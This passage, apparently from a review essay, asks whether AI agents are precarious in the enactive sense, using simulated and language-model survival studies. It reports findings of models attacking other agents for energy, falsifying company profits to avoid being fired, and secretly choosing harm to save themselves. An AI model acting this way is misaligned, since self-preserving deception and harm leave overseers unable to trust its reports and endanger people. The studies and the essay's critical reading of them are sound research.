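Chen and Chen's own agent is a small program that learns from experience, not a language model. It starts with a health of 350, which can only fall, and its life ends at zero. In each encounter, a partner makes a request and the agent chooses one of four actions:

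- Refusing silently costs nothing.
- Refusing while asking for protection has a base cost of 0.25.
- Answering and appealing for protection has a base cost of 1.75.
- Answering and proposing protection as a fair exchange also has a base cost of 1.75.

Each encounter also includes four rounds of ageing, with a base damage of 1 each. If the partner agrees to protect the agent, the ageing does no damage, but the agent still pays for its action. Apart from random variation, an event with base damage b lowers a health of h by

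b × (2 − h/350)

The same event thus does nearly twice as much damage near death as at full health. An agent that always stayed silent would die after about 61 encounters. One that always refused, asked for protection and received it would die after about 970.

The agent learns which way of speaking persuades each partner. It then chooses an action by estimating how long it would survive after each one without further protection.

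### Resetting the body

Chen and Chen tested the role of lasting damage on 400 agents that had each lived through 60 encounters. The agents came from two separately formed populations of 200. Each agent continued from the same point under three sets of rules:

- Damage accumulated until the agent died.
- The agent took damage during an encounter, but the program restored its earlier health before the next one.
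- Its health never changed.

Under the last two, the agents pursued an outside score instead of longer survival. They earned 4 points whenever a partner protected them, minus the points deducted for the action.

In one comparison, the experimenters made an agent answer either with the wording its partners usually rewarded or with the other wording. The usually rewarded wording raised the chance of protection by about 0.30 under all three sets of rules. Protection prevents roughly one encounter's worth of ageing, so this wording also added about 0.30 encounters to the agent's expected remaining life, even when a reset was coming. The difference was exactly zero after the reset, but it carried over when damage accumulated.

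The agents then continued for up to 40 more encounters. Some used what they had learned about each partner and style of request, while others pooled all their evidence. When damage accumulated, the first group survived 1.29 encounters longer in one population and 0.97 longer in the other. With resets, the first group survived no longer than the second, but it still scored 5.8 and 4.6 more points, respectively.

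Health also affected the choice of action, but only slightly. Chen and Chen compared the choices each agent made when it could expect 50 more encounters with those it made when it could expect two. The total shift in probability between actions was 1.6 percentage points larger under accumulating damage than under resets in one population, and 1.7 points larger in the other.

Much of this follows from the design, because restoring an agent's health erases any earlier difference in health, and the outside score does not count health. The more informative result is that the learned ways of speaking still worked when damage did not last. Under the removal test, the reset is external support. It restores the agent before every encounter, whatever the agent has said, whereas a stored backup does not keep anything going.

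### What the working definition leaves out

Chen and Chen's definition keeps the idea of decline but drops the requirement that each process would run down without the others. A robot that moves into the shade when it senses sunlight cracking its casing therefore seems to qualify, even if all its processes would continue for years in full sun. The robot regulates a condition of its own integrity, that condition can deteriorate, and the damage changes what the robot does. The definition also requires regulation, which Di Paolo treats as the separate property of adaptivity.

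They acknowledge part of this difference. They say that a system with self-production, closure and norms that come from its own organisation would be a stronger case, and they do not claim to have built one.

Chen and Chen's agent comes closer to the enactive definition than their own definition requires. An observer can list two processes, the agent's requests for protection and its staying alive. Their figures imply an average life of about 88 encounters, compared with 61 for a silent agent. If the observer watches for 75 encounters, the average agent is still alive but the average silent one is not, so staying alive depends on the requests. The requests also depend on staying alive, because they stop when the agent dies. Within the simulation, the two processes are closed and precarious, although the loop is weaker than a cell's, because the agent can slow its losses but never recover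 what it has lost.

### Acting to survive

Masumori and Ikegami describe another of the six qualifying systems in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They used eight language models to control agents in a world based on *Sugarscape*, a simulation of competition for food. An agent uses 1 unit of energy when it stays still and 2 when it moves, and it dies when it runs out. They did not instruct the agents to survive, but told them that they could kill others to take their energy.

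To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. They repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
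| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but the percentages and standard deviations fit six per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when told it was a game. With so few trials, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

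They suggest that the drop may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because GPT-4o fought less when it was told that the situation was a game. But the added sentence did not change how the agent's energy ran down. Whatever precariousness the agent had was the same in both conditions, so the attacks do not measure it. The comparison between models supports the same conclusion, since GPT-4.1 faced the same rules as GPT-4o but neither attacked nor shared.

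Their own explanation of the behaviour does not require precariousness either. People write a lot about staying alive, and a model trained to predict their writing learns to reason in the same way. When an agent dies in this world, the simulation stops querying the model for that agent's next move, and the model is unaffected.

In a second experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. GPT-4o obeyed in 33.3% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always obeyed, even though the instructions warned that the poison would kill them.

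*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates behaviour from dependence even more clearly. The researchers had four language models manage a company's accounts, with five runs each, and told each model that it would lose its job if the company kept making losses. All four reported the two profitable years accurately. In the third year of losses, three reported false profits in 80% of runs and the fourth in 40%. But the threat was only a sentence in the instructions, and the program did not depend on the company's profits to keep running.

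Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios in which a system could save itself by doing harm. They asked each model for an answer to show users and a secret "inner thought", each with its own choice. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of the answers for users and 92.7% of the inner thoughts. The figures for Claude-Opus-4.1 were 1.5% and 2.9%, and it refused in another 32.3% of cases. Asking for a secret thought may invite a model to play a part, so these numbers do not show what it would do unprompted.

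Their last experiment used a persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, here self-preservation. Adjusting the model along this direction changed how often it chose harm. It does not change what the model's processes need in order to continue, just as a drug that makes a person reckless does not change their need for oxygen.

Birhane and McGann argued that if language models were under pressures like those on living things, signs of this would already be visible. Some of the behaviour in these studies looks like such a sign, but a model can produce it from its training and instructions alone.

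A willingness to die also does not show that a system is not precarious. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, even though its cells are precarious throughout its life. The same applies to self-sacrifice by AI agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes five language-model agents that share a fishery and can change its rules. Some sacrificed others and some sacrificed themselves, and how readily they did so depended on scarcity and on one sentence of framing.
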